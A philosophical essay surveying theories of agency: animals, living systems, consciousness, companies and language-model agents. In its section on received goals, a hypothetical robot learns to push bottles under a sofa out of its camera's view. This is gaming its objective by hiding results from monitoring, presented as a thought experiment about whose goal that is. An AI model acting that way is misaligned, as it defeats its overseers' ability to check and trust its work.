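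A defender of Davidson can reply that an infant's gaze shows only that the infant has picked up a pattern in how people behave. Davidson allowed that a creature without thoughts could tell colors and shapes apart, learn what keeps it alive and react to new things as it had reacted to old ones. He also did not think that successfully explaining animals' behavior in terms of beliefs showed that they had beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's movements well by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane, and would still be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built it. He granted that animals differ from missiles because their behavior is more varied and we often have no better explanation of it.

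### Whom the argument leaves out

Davidson opens his essay by saying that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature. His argument therefore excludes some humans, and would include any non-human that could understand the speech and thoughts of others. He declines to say whether dolphins, apes or computers qualify.

Davidson later wrote about machines when he discussed Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He saw no reason in principle why an artifact could not think and act, whether it was made of silicon or, in his example, reconstituted orange juice. But he thought a typed conversation was the wrong evidence, because the interrogator sees the computer's words without seeing how they connect with anything. If a programmer has arranged for a machine to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, the knowledge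 of dogs may be entirely the programmer's. To mean something by its words, the machine would need to have learned from its own dealings with the world. Davidson added that a human interpreter would have to be able to understand the machine, and that it would therefore have to resemble a person physically in important ways. This is the closest he came to the species claim, though his condition concerns resemblance rather than descent.

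The condition about history is more pressing for AI agents built on language models, because they write fluently and learned to do so largely from text that people wrote. Davidson would not have accepted fluency alone as proof that they mean anything by what they write.

### The spider on strings

Someone could accept everything Davidson says about belief and still deny that an agent needs beliefs in his demanding sense. Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to deny it in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He compared a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs a child moves in exactly the same way by pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider moves its own legs. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as the one between raising one's arm and having someone else lift it. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, reconstructs the rest of the argument.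 Spiders don't have intentions or deliberate, so intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders. If the contrast is the same in people, intentions can't explain it in people either.

*Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* raises the objection that spiders may have intentions, using the example of *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. It also quotes the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts, but that many animals without such intentions still have flexible control over what they do. The objection threatens Frankfurt's conclusion about people more than it threatens the claim that spiders act, because if a stalking spider has intentions, even the standard conception should count it as an agent.

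The assumption that the contrast is the same is more doubtful. A toy car driven by its motor also differs from one pushed by a child, but the motor doesn't make the car an agent. Frankfurt's account of action excludes the car because it requires a creature to guide its movement, so that it would adjust if something interfered, and the car just stops at a chair leg. His account also requires that the guidance be the creature's own and not that of some mechanism inside it, which is why a person doesn't act when her pupils widen in the dark. That distinction is clear enough for people, but it is harder to say how a spider differs from its mechanisms.

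Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, looks for agency in coordinated behavior by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities and not merely from one of its subsystems. Such behavior can be action without intention, and perhaps without any representation of the world. Burge is willing to say that a paramecium, a single-celled creature covered in tiny beating hairs, swims.

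Steward would extend agency to many animals but doubts that a paramecium is an agent. Research from the 1920s and 1930s found that a paramecium's direction of movement depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. If these fix everything it does, Steward suggests, nothing remains for the paramecium to settle, and it may be no more an agent than a self-driving car. A cow wandering across a field seems different. It can't decide to give up grazing, but it may settle exactly when and where it takes its next step, and earlier events need not have determined this.

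Steward's requirement implies that if causes determine everything that happens, neither cows nor people are agents. Steward accepts that the view needs an account of how a creature can settle something that is neither determined nor a matter of chance. Frankfurt's contrast doesn't need such an account, since we can tell a walking spider from a puppet without knowing whether determinism is true.

Steward also mentions actions that people barely notice, such as scratching an itch absent-mindedly or fiddling with jewelry. These seem to be things a person does without intending to, so they are good evidence that an action need not come from an intention. But the person who scratches has plenty of intentions about other things, so we need creatures like the spider to show that an agent can lack intentions altogether.

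### What rats know about levers

Behavior can look purposeful without being so. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo mention the Sphex wasp, which appears to check for predators before entering its nest but is following a rigid routine. A rat that presses a lever for food might likewise be repeating a habit, with no idea of what pressing leads to. Psychologists can test for this by making the food unattractive after the rat has learned to press and then seeing whether it still presses, a method called outcome devaluation.

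Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a careful version in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived from time to time regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever unavailable, the experimenters paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. Some rats came to dislike the pellets they had worked for, and others the free ones. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the rats that disliked the free ones.

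Rats in both groups had felt sick and come to dislike a food, so sickness alone can't explain the difference. They also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because pressing produced nothing. They seem to have combined what they remembered about the lever with how they now felt about the food. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after the food had lost its appeal, as a person might drive to the office on a day off. Researchers can therefore use this method to distinguish a goal-directed action from a habit in the same species with the same lever.

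Davidson could still say that the rats' behavior changed without their ever grasping that a belief can be false. But that requirement looks less relevant to whether they act, since a rat with moderate training seems to meet the functional definition. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having concepts for them, as long as its means and ends are separable. Such an animal can fail and try again, or try a different means to the same end, and what it perceives does not fix a single response. The rats show part of this pattern, since they responded differently to the same lever depending on what they now wanted. If that is enough for agency, the so-far claim is false.

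### Is human agency a different kind of thing?

Human beings also have many capacities that rats lack, such as the capacity to have desires about their desires, as Frankfurt's smoker does. But Frankfurt did not treat such desires as a condition of agency. He thought that some other animals have motives and make choices, and he plainly regarded spiders as agents.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that Frankfurt had overlooked the difference between wanting to be rid of a desire and judging it unworthy. A smoker might want to lose the craving only because cigarettes are expensive, whereas someone might resist an urge to hurt a rival because it is spiteful. For Taylor, something is an agent because things matter to it. He thought that things matter to animals, but that machines have purposes only in relation to the people who design or use them. Humans also have concerns, such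 as shame and dignity, that mean nothing to a cow. Taylor thought such concerns set humans apart, rather than a greater ability to calculate how to reach their goals. He therefore counted animals as agents, though he thought human agency was distinctive.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) uses Taylor's view to argue that AI systems are not ethical agents, and contrasts that view with List and Pettit's definition, which many AI systems seem to meet. Dai's subject is moral decision-making and who can be accountable for harm. A system could be an agent without being a moral agent, like Ferrero's dog.

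Some philosophers raise a deeper challenge because they think that reason changes everything else about the animal that has it. Steward reports that Matthew Boyle reads Aristotle as treating rationality as a whole way of living, which builds on and transforms animal life just as animal life builds on and transforms plant life. Human action would then differ from that of other animals, since a person can come to see that there was a better way to do something, which arguably a dog cannot be brought to see even though it can be trained.

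However, the comparison with plants does not support the capacity claim. Animal life may transform plant life, but plants are still alive. Reason may likewise transform agency without depriving other animals of it. Not everyone agrees, either, that the best human action consists of reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reading of the *Daode Jing*, a Chinese classic, on which the highest forms of human agency are in some sense beyond reason.

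### How far the definition can stretch

*Toward a general model of agency* (Martinelli, 2023) proposes defining agency as "autonomous directedness", so that the definition can cover animals, plants, mobs, institutions, ecosystems, AI systems and artifacts. Directedness here resembles intentionality but is weaker. It requires no purpose and no mind, let alone language or reflection. Martinelli distinguishes active, reactive and proactive agency, and regards the proactive level, which is characteristic of human beings, as the highest.

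Martinelli's account avoids making people the measure of every agent, and ranking agents by level leaves room for what is special about humans. We say that trees fall, landslides kill and thermostats heat, but he holds that only a few expressions of this sort describe something an agent does. If directedness doesn't require a purpose, though, whether something counts as an agent depends mostly on whether it is autonomous. A river runs toward the sea and flows around obstacles. If gravity's pull means that the river isn't autonomous, we need to explain why a stem that bends toward the light is any more autonomous, since the light triggers the bending.

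In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward uses rust to show what happens when we stretch the concept of agency too far. We may say that oxygen and water act on iron, but we could equally say that iron acts on them. The substances meet and rust forms, and none of them is more active than the others. Steward concludes that we borrowed the idea of action from animals when we began to talk about chemicals this way. The case of the spider and the child's strings is different, because we can tell whether the spider or the child is moving the legs.

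## Must an agent be alive?

One could explain Steward's contrast between rust and a spider by saying that only living things act. A living thing has something at stake in what it does, because it dies if it goes wrong badly enough or for long enough. A thermostat is not harmed if it lets the house freeze.

### Three conditions for a minimal agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares definitions of "agent" from robotics, biology and other fields. Most of them rely on words such as "action" and "goal" that need explaining as much as "agent" does. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. The paper turns this idea into three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

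The first is individuality, which means that the system itself creates the boundary between it and its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our interests group them together. A gas in a tank is bounded only by the tank, whereas a living cell builds and repairs its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need a second observer, and so on without end. But this shows only that some agents must create their own boundaries. A living observer could draw the boundary around a robot, and the regress would stop there.

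The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings. Energy supply helps identify the source only in some cases. A cell that pumps ions (charged particles) across its membrane, against the direction in which they would drift, spends energy to do so, while a cell that bursts because water has seeped in does not. But a gliding bird is still an active source of its flight, even though the wind does nearly all the work. Statistics about what influences what aren't enough to identify the source either. Except for a split second at the start, a person diving into the sea and a person falling off a cliff move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both movements.

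Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system changes the terms of the interaction. They express this in three equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change depending on the state of both. The third breaks the symmetry because, during some period T, the system changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q. Before the jump, the diver is standing on solid ground. A few muscle movements replace that condition with free fall, and gravity pulls the diver down. The bird does something similar whenever it tilts a wing. The paper describes this formal version as incomplete, partly because the modeler must often choose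 what to treat as a condition and what to treat as a state.

The third condition is normativity. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts in the person's body and uses their energy, but it isn't an action, because it serves no goal of theirs. A norm is something that a system can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The norm must also come from the system itself, so an observer's judgment that the system has done well isn't enough.

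Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Creates its own boundary? | Active source? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water or sugar enters passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
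| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These judgments apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when pouring tea, and the kitten is an agent when it pounces.

The bacterium gets its norms from its chemistry. Its reactions supply one another's ingredients and maintain the membrane that holds them together, and any one of them would soon stop without the others. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, and some other chemicals are bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues call such a self-sustaining network autonomous. In their final definition, an agent is an autonomous system that regulates its exchanges with its environment in ways that help keep it going. A protocell, a very simple cell-like system that researchers can simulate or partly build, could meet this definition by pumping ions to keep its internal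 concentrations within workable limits.

A robot built to navigate an arena does not meet this condition. Its parts hold together and it moves as a unit, but its designers decided what counts as success, and nothing it does keeps it in existence. Pettit's bottle-righting robot fails for the same reasons.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, although their clearest example of an agent is a bacterium. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, as long as they sustain one another as the reactions in a cell do.

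### Kauffman's work cycles

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman tied agency more closely to life. In *Investigations* (2000), he proposed that a system that can act on its own behalf must be able to reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. In a work cycle, a system takes in energy, uses some of it to do work and returns to its starting state. A bacterium meets both conditions. A steam engine performs work cycles but doesn't reproduce, while a growing crystal spreads its own pattern without performing a work cycle. Kauffman suspected that the two conditions also define life.

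The work cycle matters because energy does useful work only when something channels it. Gunpowder that burns in the open scatters its energy in every direction, while a cannon's barrel directs the energy at the ball. People make the barrel, but a cell uses the energy it channels to build more of the structures that channel it.

Requiring agents to be able to reproduce seems to be a mistake. A mule can't reproduce, yet it can pull a cart or refuse to. Its cells reproduce by dividing, but the whole mule does the pulling or refusing. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a system maintain itself, without requiring that it reproduce.

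### An argument that only living things are agents

These ideas suggest the following argument:

- An agent acts by its own norms.
- A norm is a system's own only if the system's existence depends on its activity.
- Only living things depend on their own activity in this way.
- So only living things are agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues come close to accepting the first two premises, but they reject the third.

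Pettit's robot casts doubt on the first premise. Its makers decided that bottles should stand upright, but the goal is also a state inside the robot that guides what it does. The Parkinson's tremor doesn't show that this is insufficient, because no goal guides a tremor. We can exclude the tremor by requiring that a goal in the system guide the movement, without also requiring that the goal originate there. Observers can apply their own standards to almost anything, and someone who wants shade might say that a passing cloud has succeeded. The robot differs from the cloud because something inside it works toward the result. A defender of the first premise therefore has to say what the robot still lacks, and the natural answer is that it makes no difference to the robot whether the bottle stands or falls.

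The second premise is about what would make such a difference. If a bacterium runs out of food, it stops existing, so finding food matters to it. This explanation works less well for people who act against their own survival. A hunger striker knows that eating would keep her alive, and her refusal to eat is a very clear case of acting by her own norms. The problem also arises with other animals. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in their one breeding season that they die soon afterward.

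Read literally, the premise allows for both the hunger striker and the antechinus, since both are living things that need food. But this need seems to be the wrong sort of link, because the fact that the hunger striker would die without food doesn't explain why her political commitment is hers.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) offer a better explanation in *Transforming Agency*. They hold that, in animals with brains, a second self-sustaining network forms on top of metabolism. This network consists of habits, which last only as long as the animal keeps exercising them and which together make up an identity. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because doing so is part of who she is. The hunger striker would then be preserving her identity at the expense of her body.

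This requirement covers many cases, but it can be interpreted too broadly. A smoker who quits after thirty years gives up a habit, and perhaps also part of his identity. If we can always say that such a person is preserving some deeper identity, the requirement no longer excludes anything. The rats that pressed a lever less after coming to dislike its pellets also seem to have acted on a preference of their own, though neither their lives nor their identities depended on those pellets.

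A system's norms could also come from other sources. Natural selection explains the antechinus's frantic mating, since males that mated this way left more offspring than males that held back. But selection can't be the only source of norms, because a bacterium newly assembled by chemists would have no ancestors and would still starve without sugar. The rats acquired their norm by learning. Frankfurt's smoker, who wishes his craving would go away, has a norm that comes from reflecting on his own desires. So depending on one's own activity may be one way to have norms of one's own, but the second premise, that it is the only way, is much harder to defend.

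The third premise is false as stated. A candle flame melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane's winds increase the evaporation that powers the storm. Each lasts only as long as it stays active, and neither is alive. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, an essay on the debate among biologists, distinguishes hurricanes from organisms because hurricanes "just are" while living things have goals, but this distinction doesn't explain the difference.

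The definition from Barandiaran and colleagues suggests an explanation, because it requires an agent to adjust its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help it continue. When a bacterium swims into water with less sugar, it changes how often its flagella reverse direction, and so tends to head back toward food. A hurricane weakens when it drifts over land, but nothing in it turns it back toward warm water. A tornado likewise does nothing different when conditions start to weaken it. Kauffman's definition also excludes both kinds of storm, since they don't reproduce.

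We could repair the premise by saying that only living things both depend on their activity and regulate it. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low regulates its activity, but doesn't depend on it in the same way. If it fails to reach the dock, it stays intact until someone charges it. Some living things can also stay intact while inactive. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, survive for years with almost no metabolism and revive in water. But an active tardigrade has to keep rebuilding itself, unlike an active vacuum cleaner.

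Even the repaired premise may eventually fail. Suppose researchers build a protocell that maintains its membrane, takes in fuel and swims away from poisons, and suppose it counts as an agent. If it isn't alive, the premise is false. If it is alive, agents can be artificial, and the argument no longer excludes machines as such. If we call it alive simply because it maintains and regulates itself, "agents must be alive" means only that agents must maintain and regulate themselves.

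The appeal to habits is the best defense of the second premise, since it allows norms that don't serve survival, but it makes the third premise less plausible. If a network of self-sustaining habits is enough, it is not clear why the habits must belong to something with a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues see this as an opportunity for robotics, because a robot might come to act in ways that sustain its own patterns of behavior.

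### Biologists who disagree about organisms

The argument also assumes that living things act, which some biologists and philosophers of biology deny. In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a neutrophil, a human white blood cell, crawling among red blood cells after a zigzagging bacterium, which it eventually caught and engulfed. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) uses the film to introduce the question of whether the cell's behavior is agency, which it defines as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment.

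Some biologists say that everything alive is an agent. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé write that "there is no life without agency." Sultan, Moczek and the philosopher Walsh (2021) argue that biology needs the concept of agency because explanations centered on genes leave gaps, for example about how complex new traits originate. They define agency as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its own structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. This definition does not require consciousness or intention.

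One piece of evidence for their side is that animals' behavior can affect their evolution. If some animals start eating a new plant, perhaps only because they were exploring, their descendants may face different selective pressures. Quanta Magazine also gives the example of a hare running from a fox. The hare's genes helped build its brain and may have made it cautious, but they don't determine whether it darts left or right. The hare has to work that out from what it sees and has learned.

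DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experimental research. They argue that feedback mechanisms produced by natural selection explain the same facts better. According to Quanta, they also object that it is circular to say an organism did something because of its agency. DiFrisco considers agency a psychological concept that comes from how people talk about one another's intentions and deliberation. He accepts that organisms are goal-directed, but only in the sense that selection has adapted them to achieve certain things. In his view, nobody can test whether an organism devises its own goals unless the organism can report its mental states.

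Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that their target is too broad. He agrees that it would take strong evidence to show that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. But people who think bacteria are agents needn't make that claim. Sultan thinks agency results from natural physical processes. A mechanism that makes a bacterium swim toward food might be what its agency consists of, just as muscles and nerves are part of how a person walks.

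DiFrisco's point about testing seems too strong for animals that learn, but it is harder to answer for simple organisms. The experiments on devalued food distinguished goals from habits in rats, even though rats can't report anything. The experiments worked because a rat can learn separately what a lever does and whether a food is worth having. For an organism that can't learn this way, we would need other evidence that it has a goal of its own and not just a response that selection has shaped.

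The philosopher Samir Okasha separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the claim that it is useful to treat them as if they were. Treating them as agents can help biologists understand adaptations. One of his examples, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is the cactus, whose spines evolved as protection against animals that would eat it. We can think of the cactus as an agent that wants to survive and of the spines as its strategy, although the cactus never chose to grow them. As for the claim that organisms really are agents, biologists have long known that organisms can respond in different ways, an ability called plasticity, and Okasha told Quanta that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for it.

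Okasha also looked for a sense of "agent" that would pick out what is special about organisms. Moss's *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024) describes the four senses Okasha considered. An agent could be anything whose behavior has an internal cause, anything that responds flexibly to its environment, anything that chooses consistently, or anything that acts on beliefs and desires. Okasha found flexible response the closest fit, but some machines and some parts of organisms also respond flexibly. He concluded that all four senses miss the autonomy that sets organisms apart. Moss objects that this search may be circular. If we decide in advance that agency must be whatever is special about organisms, we can't then discover that only organisms have it.

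If only whole organisms can be agents, the neutrophil is an awkward case. It is alive, but it is one of a person's cells and not an organism itself, so it wouldn't be an agent, although a free-living amoeba that hunted bacteria in much the same way would be.

Immanuel Kant anticipated part of this dispute in 1790. He held that every part of an organism is both an end and a means, and that people can't study living things without judging them to have purposes. But he regarded this as a rule for human inquiry, not as knowledge of how nature produces organisms. Okasha's as-if claim is similar, while Barandiaran and colleagues try to do what Kant thought impossible and explain in physical terms how something can have a purpose of its own. Their success depends mainly on whether sugar is a goal for a bacterium just because the bacterium needs it to keep existing. A critic can accept their account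 of the bacterium's chemistry and still answer that sugar is only a cause of the bacterium's continued existence.

### Language models and received goals

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it is not an autonomous agent. They say it fails the individuality condition because it neither produces nor sustains itself. It is even hard to say what would count as the system. The candidates include the text being processed, the network of mathematical operations that transforms it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

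They also find that a language model has no norms of its own. Engineers choose the formula that measures its errors during training, and the model is in no danger if it gets things wrong. They cite as evidence that a language model can often identify its mistakes when asked but not otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, since they themselves report that newer "reasoning" models have planning and self-evaluation built in. But their main objection remains, because a model that checks its own work could still be using a standard that came from elsewhere.

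Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A basic chatbot responds only when it receives a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. But everything the model writes becomes part of its next input, and developers can add memory, planning and software tools, so the system partly shapes what it does next.

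"Transforming Agency" calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" rather than an agent. ChatGPT carries out operations, which people can interpret as serving some end, but it doesn't perform actions. It learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so its output is organized as if it had purposes too. The paper acknowledges that this conclusion depends on the theory one starts from. If having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models can easily count as agents. The conclusion will therefore not persuade someone who accepts the functional definition and sees no reason why an agent must keep itself in existence.

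Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose three terms. "Agentic" systems, such as those built on language models, appear to pursue goals autonomously. "Agential" systems really are autonomous, and produce and maintain themselves. "Non-agentic" systems are tools that don't appear autonomous. They say that for now only organisms are arguably agential, which allows for artificial agential systems later.

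They also argue that words such as "belief" and "goal" are only glosses on what a language model really does, which is to transform large arrays of numbers. This is a weaker reason to deny that it is an agent. Someone could correctly describe a brain as cells exchanging ions, but that wouldn't show that people lack goals.

Another argument concerns where a machine's goals come from. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) point out that organisms constantly have to counteract decay by making their own components. They think it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own, and argue that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it. On this view, an AI agent that books a flight is serving the traveler's goal and has no goals of its own.

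One reply is that people also get their goals from outside. Nobody chose to like sugar or fear heights, and much of what people want later comes from their parents, teachers and friends. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, hardly anyone has goals of their own.

Soto and Sonnenschein's side can answer that an engineer builds a machine to get something the engineer wants, whereas evolution doesn't want anything, so a person who likes sugar isn't serving evolution's purposes. But suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family farm, and she grows up wanting to run it. Her parents had a purpose in giving her this goal, and it is still hers. That seems to be because she can weigh it against other things she cares about, change her mind about what running the farm well would involve, or sell the farm and study law.

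If that is right, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether it can revise its goals, not on where they came from. Chai and Railton observe that agents in nature form and modify their end goals as well as their plans, and they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside. They also discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It discovered new moves, and according to its developers it played better as they removed human input. This shows how independent a machine's methods can become, but AlphaZero could not revise its goal of winning.

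*Desire homuncularism* suggests there may be some truth in the common feeling that AI systems can't have minds because they are "just programmed" and "not alive". Minds may need a kind of caring that is built from many parts, as it is in living things. But the essay defines this caring by what it does, so a system made of other materials could in principle have it.

A machine might also end up with a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose engineers train a robot to tidy up bottles, and it learns to push them under the sofa, where its camera can't see them. Hiding bottles isn't the engineers' goal, so it belongs to the robot if a machine's goal is its own whenever it isn't anyone else's. On Barandiaran and colleagues' view it still doesn't belong to the robot, because the robot won't be harmed if someone moves the sofa and exposes the bottles.

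An operator could make an AI agent's existence depend on its work by deleting the agent if it failed to earn enough money to pay for its own computing. The agent might then adjust what it did whenever its funds ran low. But its existence would depend on its work only because the operator had made a rule, whereas no one has to make a rule for a bacterium to starve without food.

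## Must an agent be conscious?

A bacterium needs sugar to survive, but as far as anyone knows it never feels hungry. People who doubt that anything can matter to a robot may be thinking of feeling rather than survival. If so, they should also doubt that anything can matter to a bacterium. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, however, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) hold that a bacterium pursues nutrients purposefully without being aware of anything, so basic agency doesn't require consciousness. Others think that only something capable of being conscious can have a goal.

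### Experience, awareness and the feeling of control

"Conscious" has several meanings that bear on action. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* gives pain, dizziness and the way colors look as examples of phenomenal consciousness. A more specific meaning is awareness of what one is doing. A woman pouring tea normally knows that she is pouring it. She also has a feeling of control, the sense that she is making the movement and not just undergoing it.

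The feeling of control is the easiest of these to separate from agency, because it can be wrong. Someone who presses a disconnected elevator button may feel that they closed the doors, while people at a Ouija board push the pointer without feeling that they are moving it. Pacherie discusses minimal agency before conscious agency, and asks how reliable such feelings are and what part they play in causing actions. Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is controlling their arm as they reach for a glass they want. Even someone who had felt this way since birth would still be getting a drink. So an agent doesn't seem to need to feel in control, or to have ever felt that way.

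The philosopher Tim Bayne draws a different lesson from another disorder, anarchic hand syndrome. After certain brain injuries, a patient's hand may undo buttons or grab objects with good coordination, although the patient disowns the movements and may use the other hand to stop them. Bayne takes this as a reason to be suspicious of unconscious volition, and argues that volition is always conscious. The patient indeed doesn't seem to be undoing the buttons, but can watch the hand and know exactly what it is doing, so the patient doesn't lack awareness of the movement. The patient might lack a conscious volition, as Bayne thinks, or might lack any connection between the movement and what they want, which a system that had never been conscious could have.

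People often act with little awareness of what they are doing. Steward's absent-minded scratcher is one example, and Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions that drivers aren't aware of every press of the brake. An experienced driver's movements may be actions only because the driver made them consciously while learning, but this wouldn't explain why scratching is an action, since people don't learn to scratch by attending to each movement.

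Longer tasks require an agent to keep track of what it is doing, though this may not require experience. The philosopher Ned Block called a mental state "access conscious" if its content is available to other systems, such as memory and reasoning, whether or not the state feels like anything. A robot that recorded which bottles it had already stood up, and used the record to choose the next one, would have something like access consciousness. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness but denies that they need phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. The hardest case is therefore a system that keeps track of its own behavior but has never experienced anything.

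### Searle's connection principle

One argument that such a system could not act goes as follows:

- An agent acts on states that are about something, such as beliefs and goals.
- Only a being that is conscious, or could be, really has states that are about something.
- So every agent is conscious or could be.

Philosophers say a mental state has "intentionality" when it is about something. The word is confusing here because it suggests doing something on purpose, and a belief can be about the weather without anyone doing that. The words "could be" allow for people in dreamless sleep, who still have beliefs and can wake up.

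The American philosopher John Searle defended the second premise. He distinguished intrinsic intentionality, such as a person's thirst being about water, from "as-if" intentionality, such as a river "wanting" to reach the sea, which is only a manner of speaking. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) proposed the "connection principle" that every unconscious state with intrinsic intentionality must be accessible to consciousness in principle.

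Searle's reason was that we always think of things under some aspect. A woman who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same substance. Searle thought that no description of her neurons or behavior could settle which of the two she wants, because the difference lies in how things seem to her. While a desire is unconscious, nothing seems any way to her through it. He argued that it can still be a desire for water, but only because it could become conscious, and she would then think of what she wants as water.

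Searle aimed this argument at cognitive scientists, who often explain seeing and speaking by unconscious rules that nobody could ever bring to mind. He thought the mind contained no such rules. In their place he put a brain mechanism that produces a pattern of behavior useful to the organism, much as Darwin replaced purposes in nature with causes and their useful effects. Searle had already denied in 1980 that a computer could understand anything just by running the right program. In a passage that Gudmunsen (2023) quotes in *Artificial Moral Agency*, he said that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of their programmers and users. He allowed that an artifact might think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, perhaps using a different chemistry.

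The philosopher Uriah Kriegel finds two claims in Searle's writing. The first is that only a being that could have conscious intentional states has any intentional states. The second is that every unconscious intentional state could itself become conscious. The argument about agents needs only the first claim, so it avoids the problem that ordinary forgetting poses for the second.

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore point out that people with a word on the tip of their tongue guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance, so they seem to represent the word unconsciously. According to one theory, each word has a level of activation, and a person consciously remembers the word once this level crosses a threshold. A representation has very different effects above and below the threshold. If a mental state's kind depends on its effects, then having a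 word on the tip of one's tongue and consciously remembering it may be different states, and the first could never have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical and that nothing depends on the details of the theory.

They find the claim about beings plausible. They think it is consistent with cognitive science, since the unconscious states that psychologists study all belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But they object that Searle doesn't explain why intentionality should depend on consciousness. As they read him, his only argument is that he can't think of anything else that distinguishes real intentionality from the as-if kind. They reply that nothing he says rules out other differences, even relative humidity.

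This is a little unfair, since the point about aspects is meant to explain the connection. But the explanation works only if every state with an aspect of its own is conscious. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces this assumption to the "Cartesian" view that having a subjective perspective implies being conscious, and argues against that view.

Functionalists also reject the assumption. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and how it combines with other states to produce behavior. The woman who wants water will go to the tap and ignore a bottle labeled "H2O", so how she thinks of water affects her behavior. Similarly, if Pettit's robot recognizes bottles by their outline, it will also stand up a vase with that outline and ignore a bottle with an unusual one. It responds to things under one aspect and not another, whether or not it feels anything.

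Searle could answer that the robot's behavior fits several descriptions, since its goal might concern bottles, outlines, or patterns in its camera's image. But this suggests only that the robot's goal is less definite than a person's. Similarly, Malcolm's dog runs to the oak tree even though it is hard to say exactly what the dog believes about the tree.

Semler observes that the main theories of belief don't mention experience. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on this belief by taking her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. Theories that define desire by pleasure do mention experience, but they face a difficulty. If satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of the satisfaction and not part of the desire. These examples show that particular beliefs and desires needn't feel like anything. They don't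 refute Searle's claim about beings, because Kaitlyn is conscious.

### Do companies only act "as if"?

Manuel Velasquez used the same distinction to deny that companies act. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), he first argued that a company's actions always originate in its members, whose intentions the company carries out and helps to shape. He later added that people literally have intentions because each person has a conscious mind to hold them, while a group has only "as if" intentions. Attributing intentions to a group is sometimes an analogy, as when a newspaper calls a bank nervous, and sometimes a decision, common in law, to treat the group as though it had intentions of its own.

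Christian List holds that companies can literally be agents without any consciousness of their own, because they can meet the functional definition. Social scientists describe firms, courts and states as pursuing goals, and couldn't otherwise make sense of what they do. List thinks we should take this description at face value.

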